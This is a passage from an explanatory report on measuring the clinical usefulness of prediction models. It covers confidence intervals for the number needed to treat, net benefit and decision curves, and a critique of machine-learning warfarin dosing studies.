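To get a confidence interval for the number needed to treat (NNT), researchers take the reciprocals of the two ends of the interval for the absolute risk reduction (ARR) and swap their order. *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat* (Altman, 1998) gives an example in which an ARR of 10 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 15, corresponds to an NNT of 10, with an interval from 6.7 to 20.

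Taking reciprocals of the ARR's confidence limits seems to fail when the ARR's interval includes zero. If the interval runs from −5 to 25 percentage points, the reciprocals are −20 and 4. An interval from −20 to 4 contains impossible values, such as an NNT of zero, and leaves out the best estimate, an NNT of 10.

The problem arises because the NNT grows without limit as the ARR shrinks towards zero, and is infinite at zero. When the ARR is negative, the treatment does net harm, and the number of patients treated for each one harmed is very large at first and falls as the harm grows. The interval therefore runs from 4 through 10 to infinity, then down to 20 on the harm side. Altman labels the two sides NNTB (for benefit) and NNTH (for harm) and writes the result as NNTB 10 (NNTH 20 to ∞ to NNTB 4). For a graph, he recommends plotting the results on the ARR scale and relabelling the axis.

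Some researchers avoid the awkwardness by leaving out the interval when a result is not statistically significant. Altman objects that this is when readers most need it. He describes a trial comparing two drugs for nausea, ondansetron and droperidol, whose report gave an NNT of −12.5 with an interval from −3.7 to infinity. Written in full, the result is NNTH 12.5 (NNTH 3.7 to ∞ to NNTB 9.1). The missing part of the interval shows that ondansetron might still be the better drug, but probably not by more than one patient in nine.

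Suppose the invented hospital ran a trial and found an ARR of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.4. It should report NNTB 167 (NNTH 500 to ∞ to NNTB 71). Most readers will find the same result easier to understand as 6 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 admissions, with an interval from 2 more to 14 fewer.

### Starting from an odds ratio or a hazard ratio

Many papers report neither event rates nor an ARR. They report an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event) in the two groups. Getting from there to an NNT requires a baseline risk, written P₀ here. *A review of risk concepts and models for predicting the risk*, a paper on stroke, has the usual formula for the first step, and *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* has the second:

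- relative risk = odds ratio / (1 + (odds ratio − 1) × P₀)
- NNT = 1 / ((1 − relative risk) × P₀)

If the odds ratio is 0.5 and the baseline risk is 40%, the relative risk is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625, so treatment lowers the risk from 40% to 25% and the NNT is 6.7. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a relative risk would get 5. With a baseline risk of 4%, the correct NNT is 51 and the mistaken one is 50, so the mistake matters only when events are common.

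A hazard ratio compares the event rates in the two groups among patients who have not yet had the event. If the ratio stays constant, the share of treated patients still event-free at a given time equals the untreated share raised to the power of the hazard ratio. Suppose 80% of untreated patients are event-free at five years and the hazard ratio is 0.75. Then 0.8 to the power 0.75 is 0.846, so 84.6% of treated patients are event-free, the ARR is 4.6 percentage points and the NNT is 22. The ratio is not constant for a treatment like Feclad, whose advantage fades, so it is safer to read the two event-free percentages off the Kaplan–Meier curves.

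*Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* recommends calculating the NNT from relative effects, since they tend to vary less between risk groups than absolute effects, and presenting NNTs for a range of baseline risks. *Do studies calculate the NNT appropriately?* reports an appraisal in which nearly a third of studies did not follow basic recommendations for the calculation.

### Objections to the NNT

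Statisticians dislike the NNT because it is undefined when the ARR is zero and because its estimates have an awkward distribution. *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* accepts both criticisms but argues that they lose their importance if the NNT is used only to explain results. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a manual for people who pool trials, similarly describes NNTs as primarily a means of communicating and interpreting results (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*).

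All the arithmetic should be done on the absolute risk reduction (ARR), with only the final result converted to a number needed to treat (NNT). For example, if a treatment has an ARR of 10 percentage points in one hospital and 1 point in another of the same size, the NNTs are 10 and 100. The average ARR is 5.5 points, so the NNT across both hospitals is about 18, whereas averaging the two NNTs would give 55.

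Several authors doubt that doctors and patients find the NNT meaningful. An NNT of 10 is a net figure, but it can lead people to imagine that one patient in ten is saved and the other nine get nothing. Out of 100 patients, the treatment might help 10 and harm nobody, or help 30 and harm 20. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) points out that each patient usually receives only one of the treatments, so nobody observes what the other would have done. A trial's event rates therefore cannot distinguish between the two cases.

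In *IAPN*, a paper on the economics of prediction tools, Wyatt, Mohammed and Spilsbury (2024) reply that much of the criticism of the NNT concerns decisions about individual patients, whereas they apply it to populations. That is a fair defence for a hospital deciding whether to buy an alert, but it doesn't help a doctor explain to one patient what a treatment will do for her.

### Who counts as treated

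The invented alert assesses 10,000 admissions and flags 1,260 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate. If the staff's response prevents deterioration in one in five of those 300 patients, 60 benefit, and the deterioration rate across all admissions falls from 4% to 3.4%.

| Patients counted | Number | Number per deterioration prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the tool assesses | 10,000 | 167 |
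| Everyone it flags | 1,260 | 21 |
| Those it flags correctly | 300 | 5 |

All three rows describe the same benefit, so a buyer who sees only the last column in a brochure can't tell whether 5 is better than 167.

Staff may also ignore some alerts. If they responded to a random half, they would prevent 30 deteriorations. Preventing each one would still take 21 responses, but would now take 42 alerts and 333 admissions. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the effect of being assigned to an intervention from the effect of adhering to it. A trial that compares all admissions with and without the alert measures the first effect, because it includes the alerts that staff ignore. This is the effect the hospital would get from installing the tool.

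Papers on prediction models often report a fourth number, the number needed to evaluate. It is 1 divided by the positive predictive value (PPV), or how many flagged patients staff must check to find one true case. For the alert, it is 1,260 divided by 300, or 4.2. It doesn't measure whether finding those cases benefits patients.

Papers use different names for this number, which causes confusion. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, a study from October 2026, describes a model with a PPV of 25.6% and reports a "number needed to screen" of 3.9. Each flag would prompt the doctor to ask one extra question, which takes about 30 seconds. The paper warns that screening programmes use the same phrase for the number of people who attend. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* cites figures of that kind: 781 women screened to prevent one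 death from breast cancer over eight years, and 1,250 people for colorectal cancer. The 3.9 is the number of patients flagged per correct flag, while the 781 includes every woman screened and is measured per death prevented.

*Serum screening with Down's syndrome markers to predict pre-eclampsia* avoids the problem by using separate terms for the women tested and the women treated. When a blood test selects pregnant women for aspirin, the "number needed to test" counts all the women tested to prevent one case of poor fetal growth, while the "number needed to treat" counts only those who test positive.

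### The number needed to benefit

The number needed to benefit is how many flagged patients staff must check and, where the flag is right, treat for one more to benefit. Liu, Bates, Wiens and Shah described it in a 2019 paper that Wyatt and colleagues cite as similar to their own approach. It combines the quality of the prediction with the effect of the action:

number needed to benefit = number needed to evaluate × NNT among correctly flagged patients

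For the alert, this is 4.2 × 5 = 21, which is within the hospital's limit of 30.

The result depends on how common deterioration is. In a hospital where only 1% of admissions deteriorate, the alert would produce 75 true flags and 990 false ones, as calculated earlier. If treatment prevented deterioration in one in five of the correctly flagged patients, it would prevent 15 deteriorations, or one for every 71 alerts. That is well over the limit, even though the software and the treatment are the same.

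Comparing the alert with responding to every patient shows what the prediction contributes. If staff gave all 10,000 patients the same response, and it again prevented deterioration in one in five of the 400 who would otherwise have deteriorated, they would prevent 80 deteriorations, or one for every 125 responses. With the alert, they would prevent one for every 21 responses, but only 60 in total.

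The NNT in the formula counts only patients who would otherwise have had the event, so it equals 1 divided by the relative risk reduction. Trials usually report an NNT that counts everyone treated, including people who would have been fine. This ordinary NNT can be converted by multiplying it by the event rate in the trial's untreated group. For example, if a trial of a rapid-response team found an NNT of 50, and 10% of patients would have deteriorated without the team, the NNT for the formula is 5. If a trial enrolled only patients whom the tool had flagged, its ordinary NNT is already the number needed to benefit, and multiplying it by 4.2 would count the false alarms twice.

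These calculations assume that false alarms neither help nor harm patients, and that treatment works as well for flagged patients as it did in the trial. There is often little evidence for the second assumption. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, published in August 2026, calculates NNTs for a readmission model by assuming a 20% relative risk reduction, and says they should be treated as illustrative. The figure of one in five used for the invented alert is the same kind of guess.

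A model that better predicts who will do badly may be worse at predicting who will benefit from treatment. Efthimiou and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with known benefits from treatment and fitted two simple models. The second model predicted outcomes better, explaining 33% of their variation against 26% for the first. But it explained only 32% of the variation in benefit, against 95% for the first, because it lacked an important interaction between a patient characteristic and the treatment. The researchers chose the two models to make this point, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

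### What each response may cost

Wyatt and colleagues turn the same quantities into a limit on spending. An intervention saves money only if

I < A × PPV / NNT

where I is the cost of the intervention per flagged patient and A is the average cost of the event. They imagine a general practice with 5,000 patients that uses a tool to pick out the 100 most likely to have an unplanned hospital admission. The PPV is 36%, so 36 of them would be admitted. The NNT is 18, so the intervention prevents two of those admissions. At £2,000 per admission it saves £4,000, and the practice can spend up to £40 on each of the 100 patients.

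The rule is easy to misapply because the NNT of 18 in Wyatt and colleagues' example counts only people who would otherwise have been admitted, although their definition, the number of people who must receive the intervention to avoid one event, sounds like the ordinary NNT. The ordinary NNT here is 50, because the practice treats 100 people and prevents two admissions. Putting 50 into the formula gives a limit of £14.40, so the practice would reject a £30 intervention that would have saved it money. Wyatt and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers the NNTs of comparable interventions, which is good advice as long as someone first converts them to the kind the formula uses.

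For the alert, A × PPV / NNT is the cost of a deterioration divided by 21. If each deterioration costs the hospital £4,200, the response to an alert must cost less than £200. Wyatt and colleagues leave out the cost of developing and installing the tool, which they say is usually much lower than the cost of acting on it. Their rule is stricter than a test of cost-effectiveness, which is how they present it, because it requires the response to save money, and health services also pay for better health. At £300 per response, the alert would fail the rule. The hospital would spend £6,300 to prevent a deterioration that would have cost it £4,200, and many health services would gladly pay the £2,100 difference.

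The rule is mainly useful for rejecting tools early. It cannot show that a tool will work, because the NNT has to be estimated, and Wyatt and colleagues note that such estimates tend to be optimistic. They cite a randomised trial of Prism, a tool for predicting emergency admissions, in 32 general practices with 230,000 patients. Unplanned admissions, emergency department visits and total costs all rose after practices received Prism, a result that no positive NNT would have described.

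### What a more accurate version adds

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a new version of the alert that raises sensitivity from 75% to 80% at the same specificity. Per 10,000 admissions, it flags 320 of the 400 patients who will deteriorate instead of 300. If staff prevent deterioration in one in five of the extra 20, 4 more patients benefit, so the NNT for the upgrade is 2,500 admissions.

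The upgrade may still be worth buying. It adds only 20 alerts, all of them correct, and takes five alerts per extra success, compared with 21 per success for the original version. At £4,200 per deterioration, the 4 extra successes save £16,800, or £1.68 per admission. The hospital would save money if the supplier's charge and the staff time for the extra alerts came to less than that.

The estimate also holds only if staff can save the newly flagged patients as often as the others. That is doubtful if these patients are harder to spot because they deteriorate suddenly. The hospital could instead keep the old version and improve its response, for instance by getting a doctor to the bedside sooner. If staff then saved one in four correctly flagged patients instead of one in five, they would prevent 15 more deteriorations per 10,000 admissions with no extra alerts, which is an NNT of 667.

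## Weighing true alarms against false ones

The upgraded alert was easy to judge because it found more patients without adding a false alarm. Most choices between tools involve a trade-off. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer, of whom 25 have an aggressive tumour. If doctors biopsy all 100, they find every tumour, but 75 men have an unpleasant procedure unnecessarily. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with a tumour. Biopsying only those 72 would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers.

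Whether the marker's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) are a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and Elkin built this judgement into the evaluation of prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their method scores each tool by its net benefit. To calculate it, they weight the false positives by how much harm they do, subtract them from the true positives, and divide by the number of patients assessed.

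### Where the formula comes from

The weight comes from the threshold probability, p, which is the risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good. A doctor with a p of 10% would biopsy a man whose risk of an aggressive tumour was 11%, but not one whose risk was 9%.

Let a, b, c and d stand for how well things turn out, on any scale, for a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. For a patient whose risk is exactly p, acting leads on average to pa + (1 − p)b, and not acting leads to pc + (1 − p)d. The doctor has no preference, so the two must be equal, which gives:

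- p × (a − c) = (1 − p) × (d − b)

Here a − c is the gain from acting on someone who has the condition, and d − b is the harm from acting on someone who doesn't. The harm of one false positive is therefore p/(1 − p) times the gain from one true positive.

Compared with acting on nobody, a tool that produces TP true positives and FP false positives among n patients achieves a total gain of TP × (a − c) − FP × (d − b). Dividing by n gives the gain per patient, and dividing by a − c makes one true positive count as 1:

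- net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The values of the four outcomes have dropped out, so nobody has to estimate them. Only p remains, and it determines how many false alarms one true case is worth. If p is 10%, then p/(1 − p) is 1/9, and one true case is worth nine false alarms. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a p of 10%, and one who would do 20 has a p of 5%.

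At a p of 10%, the net benefit of biopsying all 100 men is 0.25 − 0.75/9, or 0.167, and that of using the marker is 0.22 − 0.50/9, or 0.164. For this doctor, avoiding 25 unnecessary biopsies doesn't quite justify missing three cancers. At a p of 20%, where finding one cancer is worth only four unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit is 0.063 for biopsying everyone and 0.095 for using the marker, so the marker is the better choice.

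### The alert against two simple policies

Suppose staff at the invented hospital would answer up to ten alerts to find one patient who will deteriorate, which makes p 10%. Per 10,000 admissions, the alert produces 300 true positives and 960 false ones, so its net benefit is 0.03 − 0.096/9, or 0.0193. The alert is therefore as good as a tool that correctly flagged 193 patients per 10,000 and raised no false alarms.

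A tool has to score higher than two policies that need no model. Responding to no patients always scores zero. Responding to every patient would include all 400 who will deteriorate and 9,600 who won't, and would score 0.04 − 0.96/9, or −0.067, which is worse than responding to none.

The upgraded alert, with 320 true positives and the same 960 false positives, scores 0.0213. Park, Sul and colleagues (2023) give a shortcut for such comparisons in *How to Determine If One Diagnostic Method … Is Superior to Another*. The difference in score equals the change in sensitivity times the share of patients with the condition, plus the change in specificity times the share without it times p/(1 − p). Here the difference is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0, or 0.002.

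A gain of 0.002 in net benefit means that the hospital must assess 500 patients (1/0.002) with the new version to gain one extra net true positive. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each assessment involves. If the new version uses data already in the patient's record, 500 assessments add almost no burden. If it needs an extra blood sample, the hospital should count the sample as a harm. Vickers and his co-authors do this by asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. A hospital willing to take 200 samples per case would subtract 0.005, which is more than the 0.002 gained, so the upgrade would not be worthwhile.

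### Reading a decision curve

People disagree about p, so researchers calculate net benefit over a range of values and plot the results as a decision curve, with p along the bottom and net benefit up the side. The graph has one line for each tool, one for acting on everybody and one, flat at zero, for acting on nobody. The reader picks a value of p and looks for the highest line at that value. The table gives the same comparison for the alert.

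| p | False alarms worth one true case | Act on everybody | Alert | Upgraded alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0303 | 0.0290 | 0.0310 |
| 5% | 19 | −0.0105 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0667 | 0.0193 | 0.0213 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.2000 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.3714 | −0.0111 | −0.0091 |

The line for acting on everybody crosses zero where p equals the share of patients who have the condition, here 4%. The alert's line crosses zero where p equals its positive predictive value (PPV), about 24%. For anyone who needs a risk above 24% before acting, ignoring the alert is better than following it. When p is below about 1.1%, responding to everybody is better, because finding the 100 patients whom the original alert misses outweighs the extra false alarms.

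The table keeps the same 1,260 flags in every row, as if the alert were a yes-or-no test. A hospital that can change the alert's threshold should set it to p, so that at a p of 30% the alert flags only patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%. Net benefit can then fall below zero only if the predicted risks are wrong. Vickers and his co-authors cite a British comparison of two models that predict heart disease. At one widely used threshold, the long-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, and QRISK, a model built on British patients, did better.

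When the usual practice is to intervene in everyone, as with biopsies for men with raised PSA, a count of interventions avoided is easier to understand. At a p of 20%, the blood marker spares 25 men in 100 an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as four unnecessary biopsies, so the result is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

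### When staff cannot answer every flag

All these scores apply only if somebody acts on every flag. If the invented hospital's staff have time for only 630 responses per 10,000 admissions, and they pick the flags at random, the alert's net benefit halves to 0.0097. The upgrade then adds only 0.0008 instead of 0.002, so the hospital must assess 1,200 patients instead of 500 for each extra net true positive. Singh, Shah and Vickers provide a general method for such calculations in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*.

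Before Stanford Hospital launched a model that predicts which medical inpatients will die within 12 months, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues studied it in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (2021). The hospital wanted to offer these patients advance care planning, a conversation about what care they would want if they became too ill to decide. A palliative care nurse read the charts of 178 patients without seeing the model's predictions. For 29% of them, the nurse would not have been surprised if the patient died within a year, and the researchers treated this group as the right candidates for a conversation. The model's AUC was 0.86.

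Using costs from an earlier randomised trial, the team estimated that a conversation with the right patient saves $8,472 and one with the wrong patient costs $3,324. These figures imply a p of 28%. Nigam Shah, the study's senior author, gave a rougher break-even point of about one correct flag in three in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022).

The researchers then simulated 5,000 days on a service that admits about nine patients a day. They compared the benefit under various constraints with a best case in which every flagged patient has the conversation.

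| Constraint | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients rule it out for non-clinical reasons | Just under 75% |
| Staff have time for one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| A conversation takes two days to complete, on average | About 75% |
| A conversation takes four days to complete, on average | 62.5% |
| 10% rule it out, staff have time for three a day, and each takes two days | 66% |
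| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches half of those missed | 76% |
| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches all of those missed | 90.5% |

Delays matter because 57% of patients go home within three days, often before the family can meet the doctors. Extra ward staff would have limited benefit because there are rarely more than three suitable patients in a day. An outpatient clinic that reached half of the missed patients added more benefit than capacity for one more ward conversation a day, at every level of ward staffing the team tried. Shah told Stanford HAI that without the study the hospital might have just expanded its inpatient capacity.

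The percentages are probably optimistic. The simulation applied the daily limit only to correctly flagged patients, so conversations with the wrong patients took up no staff time. The savings come from a trial with data from 2002 and 2003, and a single nurse decided who the right patients were. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that these conversations are meant to fit care to patients' wishes, which spending does not measure. The ranking of the options is more believable than the exact percentages, although it could also change with different costs.

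### What net benefit takes for granted

Net benefit counts every true positive in full, whether or not acting on it helps. At a p of 10%, the invented alert would score 0.0193 even if the staff's response saved nobody.

The choice of p is supposed to account for the effect of treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. For a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 10%, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so p is 10%. If the drug cut the relative risk by 20%, p would be 5%.

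The invented hospital's staff chose p without considering how often treatment would work. They accepted ten alerts per true case. If they can prevent deterioration in one in five true cases, that means 50 alerts per deterioration prevented, but the hospital had set its limit at 30. Keeping to that limit raises p to about 17% and lowers the alert's net benefit to 0.0108. If staff could prevent deterioration in only one in ten, p would rise to 33% and the same flags would have a net benefit of −0.018. Whether the alert is worth using therefore depends on a treatment effect that nobody has measured. Park and colleagues recommend their version of the calculation for preliminary estimates and say that trials are still needed.

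The value of p also depends on which action follows the prediction. *A development of machine learning models to preoperatively predict insufficient clinical improvement after total knee arthroplasty* describes models that predict which patients will fail to reach the minimal clinically important difference (MCID) a year after a knee replacement. The models had a higher net benefit than intervening for every patient or for none across a wide range of p. Offering extra physiotherapy to someone who turns out not to need it does little harm, but refusing an operation to someone who would have done well does a great deal, so a range of p that suits one action would not suit the other.

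*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) deals with part of this problem by fixing the treatment guidelines first and measuring the benefit in years of life. This approach takes more data but makes the assumptions about treatment easier to see.

### Arguments about choosing p

Vickers and his co-authors answer the objection that net benefit depends on a subjective choice of p by arguing that researchers need only a reasonable range of values. They show how a urologist might set one for prostate biopsies. The urologist would not go below 5%, because roughly that share of all 70-year-olds have aggressive cancer and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The upper limit would be 20%, because few patients with a higher risk would refuse a biopsy.

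The disagreement about p matters only if the lines cross, so that no single tool has the highest net benefit across the whole range. The blood marker beats biopsying everybody only when p is above about 11%, so it would suit some of the urologist's patients but not all. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues advise treating such a tool as unproven, or as useful only where people's preferences fall in the part of the range where it does best.

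The range of reasonable risk thresholds can be very wide. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model described earlier, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations to treat one cancer properly, and at 40%, three to treat two. As with an MCID, researchers should fix the range before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose the part in which their model looks best.

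Some researchers avoid the judgement by taking p from the data. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, a paper from March 2026, defined the best threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. The 2019 guide calls using the curve to pick a threshold a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". Each value of p weighs false alarms differently, so a higher net benefit at 5% than at 20% does not make 5% the better threshold. For a well-calibrated model, net benefit never rises as p rises, so this rule would favour the lowest threshold considered, however much harm a false alarm did.

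*Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (April 2026) centred its range of thresholds on the share of people in the data who had the condition, 67.5%, and extended it 20 percentage points either side. A threshold at the top of that range treats wrongly flagging one healthy person as being as bad as missing seven people with cognitive impairment. That is hard to defend for a screening test, because a positive result normally leads to nothing worse than a fuller assessment. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold must be chosen on medical grounds, not statistical ones.

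### Summarising the curve in one number

Ranking many models by their curves is awkward, so researchers have proposed using the area under each curve, with each value of p weighted by the number of patients who hold it. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, object that this treats a true positive as equally valuable to every patient. They imagine two equally large groups, one with a p of 10% and the other with a p of 11%. Treatment and overtreatment both have trivial effects on the first group, while the decision is a matter of life and death for the second. Any sensible average would give the second group far more weight, but the values of p do not show which group has more at stake.

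The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.004 among patients with a p of 10%, and B beats A by 0.010 among an equal number with a p of 50%. If a true positive is worth the same to every patient, B is better overall. If instead a false positive is equally harmful to every patient, the first difference is multiplied by nine and the second by one, and A is better overall, by 0.036 to 0.010.

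The alternative that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose weights each value of p by how much is at stake there. Choosing the weights is a subjective judgement, but an unweighted summary involves one too. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they show that the Brier score, a common measure of how far predicted risks are from what happened, is equivalent to a weighting that peaks at a p of 50%, although most medical decisions have thresholds nearer to 0 or 100%. They offer their number as a companion to the decision curve, which seems the right role for it, because a single figure doesn't show the values of p at which a model fails.

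### How often researchers use it, and what they find

Decision curves are now a standard recommendation. Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures and listed a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve, among the four things every study should report. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed machine-learning models that predict the outcome of heart surgery and tabulated six studies. All six reported an AUC, but only two reported calibration, two a decision curve and one an external validation. The reviewers picked the six to show the range of work in the field, so the counts don't estimate how common each practice is.

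The largest of the six studies covered 227,087 British patients. Its best models had an AUC of about 0.83 for deaths in hospital, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, the conventional risk score. They also had a higher net benefit, but the study described the clinical impact as modest, and calibration did not improve. Magouliotis and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support replacing the established scores. The four studies without a decision curve do not show whether using the model would lead to better decisions than using the old score.

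Net benefit is most informative when a paper gives it as a number of patients. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, from March 2026, concerns an inflammatory reaction after surgeons repair a weakened aorta. At a p of 20%, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in the first validation and 5.9 in later patients, while treating everybody scored −4.0. The −4.0 implies that about 17 patients in 100 had the reaction, so a perfect model would have scored about 17. This model scored a little over a third of that.

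A decision curve can also show that a new model is worse than what a hospital already has. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction*, from October 2026, compared a model with APACHE IVa, an established intensive-care score, on 113,127 stays. APACHE IVa had the higher net benefit at every threshold examined, but it used 24 hours of data, while the new model used only the first six. The new model could still be worth using if doctors can help patients at six hours in ways that would be too late at 24, but the curve cannot show whether that is the case.

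## A worked case: machine-learning doses of warfarin

The blood thinner warfarin is still the only oral option for people with mechanical heart valves and is common in poorer countries, though newer drugs have replaced it for many patients. Too little warfarin lets clots form, which can cause a stroke, and too much causes bleeding. Researchers have built many machine-learning tools to choose the dose, so warfarin dosing is a good test of the measures described so far.

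Doctors check the dose with a blood test called the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as blood takes longer to clot. It is about 1 in people who don't take warfarin, and the usual target is 2 to 3. The time in therapeutic range (TTR) is the percentage of time that a patient's INR is within the target range. Patients may go weeks between tests, so researchers usually assume that the INR changes at a constant rate between them. If it rises from 2 to 4 over ten days, they count the patient as in range for the first five.

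TTR is a surrogate outcome, though a better one than most. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that patients who spend longer in range have fewer strokes. But a tool that raises TTR slightly may prevent very few strokes.

### Fourteen studies and their gaps

Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, reviewed 14 studies covering 122,411 patients. Eleven were retrospective. The reviewers counted three studies that reported any bleeding, clotting or deaths, and none of the three was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. The correct count is two, because *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* (Dryden, Song and colleagues, 2023), one of the three, gives no results for bleeding or clotting.

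None of the 14 studies assessed calibration, which for a dosing tool means whether the predicted doses are too high or too low on average. A later study, *AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), checked one model against 1,741 dosing decisions. The model's dose was more than 20% too high in 28% of cases and more than 20% too low in 5.5%. The mean absolute error, the usual measure in this literature, doesn't distinguish doses that are too high from doses that are too low, so it would not show that this model tended to overdose.

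Fülöp and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support clinical use. But they also describe the improvements as "meaningful clinical benefits" and calculate a number needed to treat (NNT) from three of the studies.

| Study | What counts as a benefit | NNT in the review | Did anyone take doses guided by the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | No INR above 3, and in range on leaving hospital | 3 | No |
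| Zeng and colleagues | No INR above 3 | 6 | No |
| Dryden and colleagues | In range on leaving hospital | 8 | Yes, up to 18 patients |
| Petch and colleagues | No stroke, other arterial clot or major bleed in a year | 91 | No |

### The NNTs of 3 and 6

Zeng and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese patients who had just had a heart valve replaced. According to Dryden and colleagues, Zeng's team built and tuned a reinforcement-learning algorithm on the records of 9,148 patients and compared it with clinicians on the records of another 1,260. Patients counted as "excellent responders" if they had no INR above 3 after surgery and left hospital with an INR between 1.8 and 2.5. The proportion of excellent responders was 41.6% for the clinicians and 80.8% for the algorithm. This difference of 39.2 percentage points gives the NNT of 3.

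Clinicians chose every dose that the 1,260 patients took. The 41.6% is therefore an observed result, but the 80.8% is an estimate of what would have happened if the patients had taken different doses. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the INR responds to warfarin. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), an algorithm easily beat standard dosing protocols on one set of simulated patients but merely matched them after the researchers changed the simulator.

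The NNT of 6 is based only on whether a patient's INR ever went above 3. Fülöp and colleagues describe it as the number of patients treated to prevent one "safety event", but most people whose INR briefly reaches 3.1 do not bleed. To estimate savings, they convert the difference of 16.4 percentage points into 16 major bleeds prevented per 1,000 patients a year, at $23,414 each. But 16.4 points is 164 patients per 1,000, not 16, and nobody knows how many of the 164 would have bled.

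### The NNT of 8

Dryden and colleagues introduced their tool as a web-based calculator at a Toronto hospital. Before that, 305 of 641 heart surgery patients (47.5%) left hospital with an INR in range. Afterwards, the published figure was 11 of 18 (61.1%). The difference of 13.5 percentage points gives an NNT of about 8.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to 36 points. In the notation described earlier, the NNT is NNTB 8 (NNTH 11 to ∞ to NNTB 3). The tool might get one more patient into range for every three treated, or put one more out of range for every 11.

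The count of 11 also leaves out two patients who left hospital with an INR in range but took less warfarin than the calculator recommended. The earlier count of 305 was not restricted by dose, so the fair comparison is 13 of 18, or 72%, which lowers the NNT to about 4. The group is so small that reclassifying two patients halves the NNT. The earlier patients had surgery between 2011 and 2019 and the later ones in 2021 and 2022, so other changes in care could also explain the difference.

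### The NNT of 91

Petch and colleagues used the records of 28,232 people who took warfarin in four trials of newer drugs. They trained a reinforcement-learning model on three of the trials. In the fourth, which had 5,730 warfarin patients at 903 clinics, they measured how closely each clinic's past dosing matched the model's advice. For every 10% increase in agreement, time in therapeutic range (TTR) was 6.78 percentage points higher and the hazard of a stroke, other arterial clot or major bleed was 11% lower (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98).

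To calculate an NNT, Fülöp and colleagues assumed that 10% of patients have such an event each year. An 11% relative reduction is then 1.1 percentage points, which gives an NNT of 91. But in the fourth trial, strokes and major bleeds added up to only about 4% a year. At that rate, the absolute risk reduction (ARR) is 0.44 percentage points and the NNT is about 227, with a confidence interval from about 130 to 1,250.

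The figure of 227 is the number of patients who would have to move to a clinic whose dosing agreed with the model 10% more for one to benefit, not the number who would have to use the model. It also assumes that the closer agreement caused the lower event rate. Clinics that adjust warfarin well may also provide better care in other ways. Petch and colleagues checked this by looking at patients in the same trial who took dabigatran, a newer drug that doesn't require INR-guided dosing. If better general care were the explanation, these patients should also have had fewer events at the clinics that agreed more with the model. Their hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.02. This makes better general care a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the interval includes a 10% reduction.

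The comparator matters even more. The researchers repeated the analysis with a simple rule that leaves the dose alone when the INR is between 2 and 3, raises it by 10% when the INR is just below that range, and lowers it by 10% when it is just above, with fixed instructions for larger deviations. For every 10% increase in agreement with this rule, the hazard was 10% lower, which gives an NNT of 250. A clinic could probably get most of the model's benefit from a printed table. Adding information such as patients' age and other medicines did not improve the model.

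### The comparison with statins

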